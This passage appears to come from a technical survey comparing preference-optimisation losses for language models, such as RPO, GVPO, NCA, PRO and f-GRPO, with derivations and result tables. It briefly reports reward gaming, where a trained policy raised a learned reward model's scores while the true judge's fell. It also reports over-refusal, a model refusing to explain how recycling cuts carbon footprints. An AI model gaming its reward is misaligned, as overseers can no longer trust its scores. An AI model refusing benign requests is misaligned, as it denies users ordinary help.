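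### RPO and the choice of distance

The squared error is only one way to compare two gaps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a framework from NVIDIA, leave the distance open. RPO, which shares its abbreviation with the unrelated method of Faye and colleagues, minimises

D( r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) , η [ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ] ),

where η rescales the scores. NVIDIA first used it to train Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, on fixed pairs and with a KL divergence as the distance. This version converts each gap into a preference probability with σ. Writing a for the implicit gap and b for the rescaled score gap, the loss is, up to a constant,

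−σ(b) log σ(a) − ( 1 − σ(b) ) log σ(−a).

The KL version, like the squared error, is lowest at a = b, but it gives relatively less weight to large gaps. At the first step, the squared error pushes a pair with a gap of 5 five times as hard as a pair with a gap of 1. The KL version pushes it only about twice as hard, because the preference probabilities are 99% and 73%. The difference between a gap of 5 and a gap of 6 also has little effect on the KL version.

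Several earlier methods fit into this framework. An infinite score gap with the KL distance gives the DPO loss, and a fixed gap with the squared distance gives IPO. With more than two responses, the KL version compares two probability distributions over the whole group, as InfoNCA (Chen et al.) does.

Sun and colleagues designed their experiments to measure how well each loss optimises a known judge. The judge was Nemotron's 340-billion-parameter reward model, which both scored the training responses and evaluated the results. For each of 120,000 prompts from real chats, they paired the best of several sampled responses with a random one. The table gives the percentage of held-out prompts on which the trained model beat the model it was trained from.

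| Offline method | Responses per prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, KL distance | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, KL distance | 4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| KTO | 2 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, squared distance | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, squared distance | 4 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

With two responses, the squared version is the loss at the start of this section. It trails the KL version by about 6 points even though both use the same scores, so the shape of the loss matters. Knowing the size of the gap did not help here, even with a noiseless judge, because the KL version does no better than DPO, which uses only the label.

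This conflicts with REBEL's result on Llama, where the squared loss matched DPO before the length adjustment and beat it afterwards. Sun and colleagues did not adjust for length, which may explain part of the difference. Pair selection may also contribute, since one study paired the best response with the worst and the other paired it with a random one. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

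The source of the responses mattered more than their number. When the policy trained on four fresh responses per prompt, the KL version rose to 78.6% on the 8B model and 85.7% on the 70B model. But in these runs, the judge scored every new response. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the figures fell to 57.3% and 52.9%. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell. Offline DPO on the same pairs did much better than either of these runs.

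### GVPO and the group average

With more than two responses to a prompt, a developer can compare each one with the group's average instead of forming pairs. GVPO (group variance policy optimisation) does this for both kinds of reward. For k responses, the loss of Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, is half of

L = Σᵢ ( [ rᵢ − mean(r) ] − [ r̂ᵢ − mean(r̂) ] )².

Let dᵢ = rᵢ − r̂ᵢ be the gap between the explicit and implicit reward of response i. The mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so rearranging the terms gives

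L = Σᵢ ( dᵢ − mean(d) )²,

which is k times the variance of d within the group. At the optimal policy, every dᵢ equals β log Z(x), so the variance is zero. The constant can be any size and the loss never needs its value. The same sum also equals the squared pairwise loss added up over all pairs and divided by k, so GVPO's loss with two responses is a quarter of REBEL's.

DRO reduces to GVPO's loss if V(x) can take any value for each prompt. GVPO therefore needs no value network, but it relies entirely on having several responses to the same prompt.

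To find the gradient, differentiate half the loss:

½∇L = Σᵢ ( dᵢ − mean(d) ) ( ∇dᵢ − ∇mean(d) ).

Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so the term with ∇mean(d) drops out. Since ∇dᵢ is −β∇log π(yᵢ|x), what remains is

½∇L = −β Σᵢ wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x), with wᵢ = dᵢ − mean(d).

The weights wᵢ sum to zero for the same reason. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes every dᵢ and their mean equally, so the weights don't change. If four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights at the first step are 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3.

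Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only minimum, whatever distribution supplies the responses, as long as that distribution can produce every response the reference model can. This condition is easy to meet in theory because language models give almost any string some probability. But with five responses per prompt, the training data leave out nearly all possible responses.

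When the responses come from the current policy, GVPO's average gradient matches that of the usual RLHF objective. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for image generators. The variance form therefore matters most when the responses come from an earlier policy or another source.

### GVPO's results

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on competition problems, with five responses per prompt. They used the previous policy as the reference, so, as in REBEL, the effective penalty shrinks during training.

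In *GVPO++*, an extended version of the paper, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report that GVPO averages 52.0% over five problem sets, compared with 46.7% for GRPO and 49.3% for the best of seven other methods. These figures probably overstate GVPO's advantage. Its 7-point lead over GRPO on AMC, one of the five sets, is a difference of six problems out of 83. The competing methods also used hyperparameters from their original papers, which may not suit this model.

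A test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is more reliable because it repeats training with ten random seeds. GVPO beat GRPO on all five sets, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The extended paper adds Reasoning Gym, a collection of over 100 generated tasks. GVPO led there in all five reported domains, by 4 to 26 points, but the paper does not report the variation between runs for these results.

An ablation removed parts of the loss that keep the policy near the reference. This penalty is the variance of the log-ratio, which expands into

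Var( log π ) − 2 Cov( log π, log π_ref ) + Var( log π_ref ).

Only the first two terms change during training. Removing either one reduced accuracy to zero on every test, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that both are essential. Both failures follow from the algebra. Without the variance term, the policy can lower the loss without limit by making likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Without the covariance term, the loss pulls all sampled responses towards the same probability, whatever their length. Removing both terms was less harmful, with 73.0% accuracy on MATH500 compared with 83.8% for the full loss, but the run without them also diverged eventually.

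To compare GVPO with DPO, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using responses that the reference model had written and a reward model had scored. Three human raters judged summaries for 100 prompts and preferred GVPO's 66% of the time. Three AI judges preferred them 60% to 75% of the time.

This is the reverse of NVIDIA's finding. The squared version of RPO is GVPO's loss multiplied by a constant, because it subtracts the average of the other responses instead of the whole group's average. With four offline responses, it did clearly worse than DPO on both Llama models. NVIDIA's tests used larger models, more prompts and, for the 8B model, three runs per method, so they deserve more weight on whether this loss beats DPO in offline training.

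*GVPO++* also extends the method to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The reward is the log-ratio between the teacher and the reference model, with β set to 1. The reference model then cancels out, and the loss becomes the variance of log(π/π_teacher) across a prompt's responses. With a Llama-based teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.0% on the mathematics tests, compared with 24.8% for a standard policy-gradient method and 19.6% for imitating the teacher's answers.

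Part of this gain comes from a length correction, which is separate from the variance loss. Zhang and colleagues divided each log-ratio by a power of the response's length because ordinary distillation made the student's answers shorter and shorter. GVPO generally did worse with little or no correction. A fair test of the variance loss would also apply a length correction to the competing methods.

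### The mean reward as a stand-in for the constant

A simpler method centres only the explicit rewards. It replaces β log Z with the average score of the sampled responses, as in the 2026 paper on approximating the log-partition function, and minimises

Σᵢ ( rᵢ − mean(r) − r̂ᵢ )².

At the first step, this loss has the same gradient as GVPO because all implicit rewards are still zero. The gradients then differ because GVPO also subtracts the mean implicit reward, which cancels any error in the level. The simpler loss uses the mean score in place of the constant, which is higher than the mean unless all scores are equal.

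In the two-response example, the mean is 0.5 and the constant is 0.620. The targets of 0.5 and −0.5 require probabilities of 0.824 for A and 0.303 for B, which sum to more than one. If the data contain both responses equally often, the closest fit gives A a probability of 0.714 instead of 0.731. The error is small at β = 1 but grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the fit gives B a probability of 0.33%, about 70 times the optimal 0.0045%. This method is therefore more conservative than exact cancellation, because it takes less probability away from weak responses at the same β.

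When responses are long and the data cover few of the possible ones, the simpler loss helps keep all of a prompt's sampled responses from becoming less likely together, because subtracting only the mean score gives each response its own target. GVPO's loss does not change when they all become less likely together, since the gaps between them stay the same. With fresh responses from the current policy, both losses give the same average update.

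### Ties, near-ties and single responses

Scores let these methods use tied pairs, which DPO has to discard. A squared loss gives tied pairs a target gap of zero, so training does not separate two responses that raters found equally helpful. Near-ties get a small target gap.

This helps only if the scores measure the gap between the two responses well. If two HelpSteer2 responses have the same score, the squared loss would train their implicit rewards to be equal, even when annotators consistently preferred one of them. A preference label would correctly train the preferred response to have the higher reward.

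Score differences, like preference labels, discard the absolute level of the scores, so the loss can make an excellent answer less likely because the same group contains a slightly better one.

A prompt with only one response contributes nothing, because the response is its own group average and so its deviation is zero for every policy. Unless a developer can score a second response automatically, this feedback is usable only with a method that supplies the constant another way, such as KTO's shared reference point or DRO's value network.

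## Classification losses that use scores

Squared-error losses set a numerical target for each implicit reward, or for the gap between two. Scores can also define a classification task, in which the policy is trained to identify which responses came from the optimal policy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced two losses based on this idea. InfoNCA compares a prompt's responses with each other, so the per-prompt constant cancels. NCA classifies each response separately and therefore has to estimate the constant. Both names refer to noise contrastive estimation, which fits a statistical model by training it to distinguish real data from artificial noise.

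### Picking out the optimal policy's response

Imagine a shuffled group of K responses to one prompt. One comes from the optimal policy and the rest come from the reference model. If response i is the odd one out, the probability of the group is π*(yᵢ|x) multiplied by the reference probabilities of the other responses. Dividing by all K reference probabilities, whose product does not depend on i, leaves

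π*(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x) = exp( rᵢ/β )/Z(x).

Before anyone looks at the scores, each response is equally likely to be the odd one out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is response i is therefore

pᵢ = exp( rᵢ/β ) / Σⱼ exp( rⱼ/β ).

Z(x) appears in every term and cancels. This formula, known as the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The policy's own guess, qᵢ, is the same formula with implicit rewards in place of scores. InfoNCA trains the guess to match the labels by minimising the cross-entropy

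L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

The loss is lowest when qᵢ = pᵢ for every response, which requires each implicit reward to equal its score plus a constant shared by the group.

Real datasets contain no responses from the optimal policy, so the labels give each ordinary response the weight it would have if the optimal policy had supplied part of the data. An exact version would also weight each group by its average of exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Chen and colleagues replace Z(x) with the group's own average, which gives every group equal weight. In theory, this doesn't change the solution, because qᵢ = pᵢ minimises a group's loss whatever weight the group has.

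### Judging one response at a time

For NCA, suppose a coin toss decides whether a single response comes from the optimal policy or the reference model. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) / ( π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ) = σ( r(x,y)/β − log Z(x) ).

With only one response, nothing cancels. The policy's guess is σ( r̂(x,y)/β ), which is correct only if r̂ equals r − β log Z(x), as in DPO's equation. Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) from the K scored responses to the prompt, which gives the loss

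L = −Σᵢ [ pᵢ log σ( r̂ᵢ/β ) + (1/K) log σ( −r̂ᵢ/β ) ].

The first part pushes each response up in proportion to its softmax label, and the second pushes all of them down equally. The two balance when σ(r̂ᵢ/β) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + 1/K), or

r̂ᵢ = β log( K pᵢ ) = rᵢ − β log( (1/K) Σⱼ exp( rⱼ/β ) ).

The last term is the estimated per-prompt constant. It makes the implicit rewards self-normalised within the group, as if the K responses were a perfect sample of the reference model's output.

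The table shows both sets of labels for four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, with β at 0.3.

| Score | InfoNCA label | NCA label | NCA's target log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.534 | 0.681 | 0.760 |
| 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.440 | −0.240 |
| 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.440 | −0.240 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.224 | −1.240 |

InfoNCA's labels sum to one because only one response can be the odd one out. NCA labels each of the four responses separately, and a label of 0.5 means that the response should keep its reference probability. InfoNCA's loss would be the same if all four log-ratios in the last column were lower by 5.

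At the first training step, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, but NCA's is half as large. Both weight each response in proportion to pᵢ − 1/K, which is 0.284 for the best response, −0.053 for the middle two and −0.178 for the worst. GVPO would give the middle two zero weight at this step because their scores equal the group's average. The two losses lower the probability of these average responses because the exponential in the softmax shifts weight toward the top of the group.

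NCA's loss treats responses separately, but each response's label p depends on the other responses in the group. With only one response, p is 1 and the target log-ratio is log 1 = 0, whatever the score. The policy therefore learns nothing from a lone score or thumbs-up, so NCA cannot replace KTO or DRO for such data.

### Two temperatures in place of β

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced β with a reward temperature T, which divides the scores used to compute the labels, and a scale c, which multiplies the log-ratio used to compute the policy's guesses. At InfoNCA's optimum, the two act like a single penalty of strength β = cT.

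DPO is the case of two responses and a vanishing temperature. As T approaches zero, the better response's label goes to 1 and the other's to 0. Only one term of the sum remains:

−log( exp(a₁)/( exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) ) ) = −log σ( a₁ − a₂ ), where aᵢ = c log( π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x) ).

This is the DPO loss with c as its β. With two responses and a higher temperature, InfoNCA is the same as the KL version of NVIDIA's RPO.

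Chen and colleagues set both T and c to 0.01 by default. At this temperature, a response that leads by half a point on a ten-point scale gets a label e⁵⁰ times as large as the next response's. Unless the top scores tie, the labels then indicate only which response is best, so InfoNCA is in effect DPO with four candidates instead of two.

For NCA, the second setting also makes the estimate of the constant inaccurate. Suppose the reference model could write only these four responses, each with a probability of 25%. The best one could then become at most four times as likely, so its log-ratio could be at most log 4, or 1.39. With one-hot labels, NCA's target is log 4 divided by c, which is 139 when c is 0.01. The target matches the correct limit only when c = 1. A smaller c sets it too high, so in practice NCA trains the model to imitate the best response in each group more than its theory requires.

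### Why likelihoods fall

Several groups have observed that DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards. The table compares DPO's loss with NCA's loss for a pair, where r̂ is the scaled log-ratio, as in DPO.

| Implicit rewards of preferred and rejected response | DPO loss | NCA loss |
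|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.313 | 1.198 |
| −9 and −10 | 0.313 | 9.000 |

DPO gives the last two rows the same loss. But if β is 0.1, an implicit reward of −9 means a log-ratio of −90, so the policy would practically never generate the preferred response. The probability taken from both responses goes to text outside the dataset, which nobody has judged.

The DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall, even though its direct effect at each training step is to raise it. The same network weights produce both responses, and the two often share phrases, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. The loss does not correct this as long as the gap between them keeps widening.

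The pairwise version of NCA does bring it back. With labels of 1 and 0, the loss is

−log σ( r̂_w ) − ½ log σ( −r̂_w ) − ½ log σ( −r̂_l ),

where w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one. The loss for the preferred response is lowest at log 2, or 0.693, and training pushes it up whenever it is below that. The push is also up to four times as strong far below the target as it is at the start. At β = 0.1, reaching the target makes the response 1,024 times as likely. The rejected response has no such floor, although the push on it fades as it falls. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, and the same contrast appeared between InfoNCA and NCA on scored groups.

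A falling likelihood is sometimes correct. With QRPO's rank rewards at β = 0.1, the better of two answers sampled from the reference model is below the 77th-percentile threshold 59% of the time, so it should usually become less likely. NCA would raise its likelihood anyway, because the best response in a group always has a label of at least 1/K and therefore a target of zero or more. This bias is sensible if the dataset's best answers are better than the policy's own, as when a stronger model wrote them, but it can slow improvement when the answers come from the reference model.

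### Results on chat and reasoning in 2024

Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's overall rating of each response. They evaluated the results with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten. They also used the first version of AlpacaEval, where win rates are far higher than on AlpacaEval 2 because the baseline is weaker. Human raters also compared some models' answers with those of the DPO model.

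| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| DPO, best response and one other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response paired with each other one | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

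InfoNCA does best on both automatic tests, but the differences are small. NCA beats DPO by 0.18 points out of ten on MT-Bench and is slightly behind it on AlpacaEval. IPO, which does not train on scores, comes within 0.07 points of NCA on MT-Bench. The DPO results come from Zephyr-β, a publicly released model, so differences in the training recipe may account for part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to the extra responses and their rewards, but a further test suggests that most of the improvement came from the responses. With two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench, almost the same as DPO. It scored 7.59 with three responses and 7.63 with four. The default temperature makes the labels nearly one-hot, so the size of the score differences can have contributed little. Performance was also less sensitive to T than to c.

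The extra responses did not help DPO in the same way, even in the two runs where it saw all four. Splitting a group into all six pairs also trains the policy on the order of the weaker responses, whereas InfoNCA with a low temperature only separates the best from the rest. That would explain why DPO did better with human raters when it used only pairs containing the best response, but its MT-Bench score fell, so the evidence is mixed. In NVIDIA's larger experiments, the KL version of RPO did no better than DPO even with four offline responses, which gives less reason to expect a gain.

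The reference model matters much more than the choice between these losses. When Chen and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with the policy's log-probability alone, MT-Bench scores fell to 4.65 for InfoNCA and 5.82 for NCA, both below the starting model. Adding an imitation term brought them back to 7.15 and 6.88.

NCA outperformed DPO most clearly on reasoning tasks, when trained on preference pairs instead of scores. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions, and added UltraFeedback pairs for the 7B model.

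| Model and method | GSM-Plus | MATH | SVAMP | ASDiv | HumanEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 28.5 | 5.8 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 12.1 | 6.4 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| 7B, NCA | 32.3 | 11.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| 8×7B, start | 57.6 | 40.1 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| 8×7B, DPO | 55.8 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| 8×7B, NCA | 61.5 | 41.6 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

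On the 7B model, about 86% of NCA's gain comes from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of elementary word problems. Chen and colleagues had not first fine-tuned this model on UltraInteract's correct solutions, so much of the gain may come from imitating them. They had done so for the larger model, and NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points. DPO's loss of 6.2 points from the same starting point is more informative. In reasoning data the preferred response is often the correct solution, and a method that makes it less likely depends on the model generating other correct ones.

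All these runs used a β of 0.1, which may suit NCA better than DPO. But in a separate search over settings on UltraFeedback, DPO sometimes collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point, and NCA did not. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good responses are rare and worth copying closely, and suggest that DPO may be better for general chat.

### A regulariser inside the DPO loss

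NCA prevents the fall by changing the classification task. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem, which they call likelihood underdetermination, to a part of the DPO loss. They warn that the resulting models can start producing strange outputs much like those of a policy that exploits a flawed reward model, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

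Write z for the gap r̂_w − r̂_l. Because 1 + e^(−z) equals e^(−z/2) multiplied by e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2), the DPO loss for a pair splits exactly into

−log σ(z) = −½ r̂_w + ½ r̂_l + log( e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) ).

The first two terms contain the feedback, each for a single response, with a weight of ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one. The last term stays the same if the labels are swapped. It is smallest when z is zero, so it acts as a regulariser that pulls the two implicit rewards together.

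With unlimited data, every response would be compared with every other. A response's weight in the feedback term would then depend on how far its average win rate is above or below one half, and the regulariser would cover all pairs of possible responses. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only for the two responses in each labelled pair. That term depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards, so both rewards can fall by the same amount without increasing the loss. The full regulariser would also pair these responses with ones outside the dataset, and the loss would increase if their rewards fell relative to those.

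Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), which Guo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, restores these comparisons with little computation. It treats all the responses outside the labelled data as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. When responses are long, this probability is almost 100% under both the policy and the reference model, so the log-ratio of the hyper response is practically zero. Guo and colleagues fix the hyper response's reward at zero in their experiments.

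If the implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 from the earlier table fall to −9 and −10, the DPO loss does not change. If the regulariser also compares each response with the hyper response, and all comparisons have equal weight, the same fall adds about 8 to the loss. This loss also has a finite minimum, where the implicit rewards are 0.76 for the preferred response and −0.76 for the rejected one, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap.

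### Pairs, binary labels and scores in one loss

The split also lets PRO use other kinds of feedback, because the feedback term needs only a weight for each response. A pair gives one positive and one negative weight, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives one positive or negative weight, and a score can give a weight of any size. The regulariser needs no labels, and a single response can be compared with the hyper response.

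The simplest case shows how PRO relates to earlier methods. Suppose a prompt has one response with a label s between 0 and 1, the feedback weight is s − ½, and the regulariser compares the response only with a hyper response fixed at zero. The loss becomes

−( s − ½ ) r̂ + log( e^(r̂/2) + e^(−r̂/2) ) = −s log σ(r̂) − ( 1 − s ) log σ(−r̂).

This loss is cross-entropy on a fractional label with a reference value of zero. It therefore determines the level of the implicit reward, but it gives each label the same target on every prompt.

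Under the optimal policy, the hyper response behaves like a single response whose explicit reward is β times the log of the average exp(r/β) over the responses it contains. It contains almost everything the reference model generates, so this reward is almost exactly β log Z(x), the per-prompt constant. Comparing a response with the hyper response therefore means comparing its score with that constant. PRO can stop likelihoods from collapsing without knowing the constant, but converting a raw score into the right weight still requires knowing how good the reference model's other answers are.

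Guo and colleagues report that PRO consistently outperformed existing methods with pairs, binary labels and scores. Their experiments cover more kinds of feedback than those on NCA, but do not separate the effect of fixing the level from the effects of other changes to the loss. That would require varying only the weight of the hyper response.

### Losses that estimate a divergence

Training a classifier to separate two sets of responses also measures how different the sets are, since the loss can be low only if they are easy to tell apart. The f-divergences are a family of such measures that includes the KL divergence, and each one leads to a different loss. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) generalises the DPO loss in a related way. It fits the target policy's likelihood ratios, which identify the policy uniquely if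 they are known for every response, and it needs no reward model or partition function. The method learns from preferences, so it does not address how to use scores.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, do start from scores. For each prompt, their method f-GRPO samples a group of responses from the previous policy and divides them at the group's average reward. Training then raises the implicit rewards of the responses above the average and lowers those of the responses below it. When the chosen divergence is Jensen-Shannon, the basic losses are −log σ(r̂) for responses above the average and −log σ(−r̂) for those below it, up to a constant. This is the cross-entropy loss for approvals and disapprovals, where a response is labeled approved if its reward is above the group's average and disapproved if it is below.

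The scores also weight the responses, but unlike in InfoNCA and NCA, they do not set finite targets. Haldar and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples, each round of f-GRPO moves all probability to above-average responses, and that repeated rounds leave only those with the highest reward. On a pass-or-fail task, one exact round would remove every failure. The optimum therefore does not depend on β or on how far the highest reward exceeds the others.

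As written, the weights are a softmax of the reward minus the response's log-probability under the previous policy. A reward difference of 1 changes a weight by a factor of 2.7, but a log-probability difference of 10, which is common between long responses, changes it by a factor of 22,000. The least likely response in a group could therefore receive nearly all the weight, whatever its reward.

Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets, using six divergences. In 30 of the 36 combinations, f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO over five tests. The gains in accuracy were mostly small. After training on LIMR, one of the datasets, the smaller model solved 60.6% of MATH500 with GRPO and 61.2% to 61.9% with the six versions of f-GRPO. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, five of the six versions did worse than GRPO.

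They also tested safety training, with scores from a learned reward model. The overall evaluation score, which averages resistance to harmful requests with general ability, was 38.2 for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and between 37.0 and 54.6 for f-GRPO, depending on the divergence. Applying the same divergences offline to labelled examples of compliance and refusal gave 51.2 to 66.1, and combining the two kinds of training gave 53.3 to 66.3. The combination beat offline training for four of the six divergences on this model, but for only two on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Haldar and colleagues attribute the weak results from scores alone to flaws in the reward model. In one example, a small model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint.

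## How well the fitted reward holds outside the data

A trained model almost never repeats a response from its dataset, so its performance depends on the implicit rewards of responses that nobody scored or compared. An implicit reward can match every label in the dataset and still rank bad responses above good ones outside it.

### A response that the data lack

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, β is 1, and the data contain only A and B. As in Azar and colleagues' example, preference pairs determine only that A should be 2.7 times as likely as B. The last column of the table gives each policy's value on the RLHF objective.

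| Policy | A | B | C (unseen) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Optimal policy | 0.697 | 0.256 | 0.047 | 0.45 |
| Another perfect fit to the pairs | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | −1.98 |
| DPO with one adjustable score per response | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.33 |

The third policy has the same DPO loss as the optimal one, although it produces the worst response 90% of the time. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which has implicit rewards that correctly follow the true reward.

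But the existence of a bad solution does not mean that training finds it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this objection to a similar, earlier counterexample in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, and the last row of the table supports them. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent from the reference model raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, which achieves about half of the possible gain. A language model can't adjust each response's score separately, so an update on A and B can also raise or lower C's.

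Exact pointwise targets would remove the ambiguity. The per-prompt constant is 0.445, so the targets for A and B are 0.555 and −0.445. Matching them gives A and B their optimal probabilities and leaves 0.047 for C. If C were several responses, the targets would still fix their total probability, but not each one's probability.

This advantage comes from the constant, which depends on the reward of the missing response. If C's reward were 3 instead of −1, the constant would be 1.706 and A's target would fall from 0.555 to −0.706. A developer who knows the constant therefore already knows something about C's reward. DRO has to learn the constant from the data, so its guarantee requires data that cover every response.

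When responses are long, even exact targets determine little about the policy, because the scored responses account for almost none of its probability. How the policy distributes the rest among unscored responses depends on how the network generalises.

### Implicit and explicit reward models under distribution shift

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with training on an explicit reward. One way to test this is to train both kinds of reward on the same pairs and measure how often each ranks new pairs correctly. The explicit reward is a language model with an added layer that outputs a score, while the implicit reward is the log-ratio of a model trained with DPO.

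*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports 35 such experiments with two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of cases, about what chance would produce. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of cases. The differences were modest, averaging 3% and reaching at most 7% across five kinds of shift.

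Two further tests each changed only one thing. In the first, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts came from the same source but a different model wrote the responses. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests. The second test is closer to what happens in training, because the policy's responses drift away from those in the original data.

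Lin and colleagues also checked whether the difference affects the policy. Starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO, they repeatedly sampled new responses, labelled them with one of the two rewards and trained again. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. They tested only one small model, but the result suggests that small differences in ranking accuracy can matter once a reward is used to label new responses.

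Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the changed-wording test used paraphrases and translations of the test responses, and the new-domain test used mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, the changed-wording test used other mathematics problems, and the new-domain test used chat and code. The figures are the share of pairs the models ranked correctly.

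| Training data and test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback, new domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH, changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH, new domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does much worse when the wording changes, but it is 10 points better on mathematics and code after training on chat. On new examples from the training distribution, Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of almost 11 points on UltraFeedback. Differences in models and training settings may explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

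### Why wording affects the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good responses through its implicit reward without learning to write them reliably. This contradicts the common explanation that an implicit reward has a harder job because the model must learn to do both. To score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, the model's total probability of writing a correct response needs to rise by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion tries, a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 requires the trained model to solve it no more than about 22,000 times in a billion.

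An experiment with a graph puzzle confirmed that an implicit reward can recognize correct answers even when the underlying model cannot generate them. The task was to judge whether a route through a graph visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although the underlying model could not produce any correct routes.

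They explain this by looking at how one training step changes the reward of an unseen response. An explicit reward is computed from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so raising the score of one response also raises the scores of others with similar representations, even if they share no words. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities. The probabilities of the possible tokens at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the others.

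Suppose a model begins an agreeing answer with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half. A training step that makes "Yes" more likely must make "Sure" less likely in the same context. In Razin and colleagues' formula, the effect on each unseen token is proportional to a coefficient, which here is +0.5 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "Sure". Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

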